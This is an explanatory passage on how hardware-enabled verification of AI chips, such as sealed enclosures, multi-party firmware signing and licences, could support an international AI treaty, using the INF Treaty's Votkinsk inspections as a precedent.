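The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for equipment at a boundary. Earlier nuclear agreements between the superpowers had relied on each side's own satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues recount that under the INF Treaty, the United States also needed to know that missiles leaving a Soviet factory were permitted.

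The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan at the gate to look inside the missile canisters.

The Soviet Union had to be sure that American equipment would not collect other secrets. The treaty's inspection protocol let Soviet escorts examine the equipment, in the inspectors' presence, to confirm that it could not do anything unrelated to the inspection. The Americans made sure the readings were genuine mainly by keeping control of the equipment. They supplied it, operated it and could station up to 30 inspectors at the site. In December 1989, after long discussions, the two governments signed a memorandum with detailed rules for inspections.

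The comparison supports boundary hardware better than it supports a guarantee processor inside an advanced chip. Soviet engineers could examine the American equipment without destroying it, and the equipment stood outside the missiles and could not disable them. A guarantee processor would continuously handle the owner's secrets and might be able to stop the owner's work.

AI computing is also harder to check than a missile. An inspector can measure a missile's size and shape once, at the factory gate, but a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in a second. At Votkinsk, the Americans could rely on thirty of their own staff to watch one factory exit. That many people could not watch every rack in a country, so governments would have to rely on signatures and seals instead.

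### Who could change the rules?

If a treaty's rules are in the chips' firmware, the parties need a way to update the rules without letting one government take control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a small group of major states or blocs should all have to sign any new rule. Each version would expire, so nobody could keep using old rules.

Because each version expires, every chip stops if the approvers cannot agree on the next one. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the old version. The table shows the consequences when there are three approvers.

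| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could stop the chips by refusing | Who could secretly keep some chips on old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one approver |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | All three together |

Requiring all three signatures would be especially dangerous if one approver had secretly freed its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Requiring two looks like the best compromise, but it would let two approvers threaten the third.

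Secret extensions are easier to prevent if each approver's signing key sits in a device that won't sign conflicting versions. That device would itself need an enclosure that all the approvers trusted, so the original problem remains.

Voting would make it easier to change the rules. If a new rule needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to block it alone. A majority could write rules against states with fewer votes, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only those states used. Major powers would probably insist on a veto.

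Davidad would like policy updates to be possible every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. An owner could hardly study or challenge a new policy in that time, so even a published update could work much like a kill switch.

Davidad also wants the devices to work with a link that physically lets data in but not out. The devices could receive new rules, and even work out their location from signed satellite broadcasts, without opening a channel for spying on the owner. This would reassure the owner, but the verifier would get no regular "all OK" messages and would have to send inspectors to collect the records.

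Approval by several parties protects owners against abusive rules only if the chip checks the signatures. A hidden backdoor could bypass the approval, so the parties would still need the inspections and joint production.

#### Misuse by governments

Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse. A government that issues operating licences, for instance, could deny one to a company it dislikes. They propose to keep enforcement out of personal devices and to always allow some computation, such as any work on a small enough cluster. They also suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone lost access. This would weaken enforcement, because one friendly government could keep a violator's chips running.

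Aarne and Petrie argue that devices that only verify would add little to governments' power, since the owner knows what is being reported and can refuse. That argument is less reassuring if refusing means losing a licence to operate or the right to buy more chips. They also concede that the technology would make some reporting requirements easier to impose.

Supporters' better argument is that governments will demand oversight anyway if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons. A device that reveals only whether the owner complied might then be less intrusive than inspectors with access to everything. Critics can reply that a system built for that emergency would remain after the emergency had passed.

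### What could a treaty use sealed chips for?

The most direct use of the enclosures is to verify a limit on training, or to show that a developer ran agreed safety tests. If there are few sealed devices, states could reserve them for testing finished models. That would take far less hardware than verifying an entire training run, but it would not reveal a model that a state kept secret.

Sealed chips could also let a country share its AI model with a country whose models are much weaker. The sender would encrypt the model and send it to sealed chips in the other country. The recipient could use the model privately but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and the sender could not withdraw it later. Aarne and Petrie think this could make a country that is falling behind less afraid of its rival, and so less tempted to attack while it still has a military advantage. States could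 also use sealed chips to cap the size of each other's models or to give each other a veto over large training runs.

Military uses are more speculative. A state might want to prove that its drones need human approval before they fire, but it could replace the sealed chip when a war began. And no chip can detect whether somebody is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it.

A treaty that covers only some data centres leaves a state free to do forbidden work elsewhere. Covering all of them would also require registering older chips and monitoring chip factories.

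#### Seals, inspectors and spies

No single measure is reliable against a state, so a treaty would combine several that fail in different ways. Tamper-evident enclosures protect the records of declared chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices should also log when they are switched off, because an unexplained gap may mean somebody was working on the enclosure. Inspectors can use these logs to choose which machines to examine.

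Seals and logs do not reveal a secret data centre full of undeclared chips. Intelligence agencies would look for one in satellite images, investigate possible front companies and notice if leading AI researchers suddenly changed their routines. Whistleblowers could help too.

Suppose inspections have a 40% chance of exposing a violation, intelligence 50% and whistleblowers 20%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

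0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

so the violation comes to light about three times in four. These percentages are only illustrative, and a state that is good at keeping secrets may evade all three at once.

A government that learns of a violation from a spy may not want to publish the evidence, because that could expose the source. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. A right to demand inspections of specific sites would help, since inspectors could then find evidence that everyone can see. The treaty would have to limit that right, or states could use it to look around unrelated military bases.

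If the main powers trust each other enough, Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, these simpler methods might make flexHEG unnecessary.

### If a party withdraws

If a state withdraws from the treaty, what happens to the sealed chips depends mostly on where they are and who can license them. If the chips are used only for verification, the state still has working chips and stops sending reports. If the chips need licences, the treaty has to specify in advance who issues them. Harack and colleagues describe three options.

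| Who controls the licences | After withdrawal |
|---|---|
| **The owner's state, under the verifier's observation** | The chips keep working |
| **The verifier** | The chips stop when their licences expire, unless the owner can defeat the mechanism |
| **Several parties together** | It depends on how many signatures a licence needs, and whether the remaining parties will provide them |

A state might accept depending on a rival for licences if the rival also depended on it for licences. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, where each side's vulnerability restrains the other. But a shared licensing system can be fragile. If every party has to sign each licence, destroying one party's key would stop the chips of states that had kept to the treaty.

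States could also keep some of their chips in a neutral country. A state that withdrew from the agreement would probably lose access to its chips there, which would discourage withdrawal. The parties could start with a few chips and add more as trust grew. The host government could still seize the building, so each side might want to be able to wipe the computers inside.

If the rules are built into the chips, a state that leaves the treaty can start making unrestricted chips while the remaining members' chips stay bound by the old rules. If every approver has to sign a change, the state that left can also veto an update that would lift those restrictions. Davidad's design would let the approvers change their own membership, but the treaty would have to let them remove a member without that member's signature. Major powers may be reluctant to accept such a clause, because the others could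 also use it to remove a state that had broken no rule.
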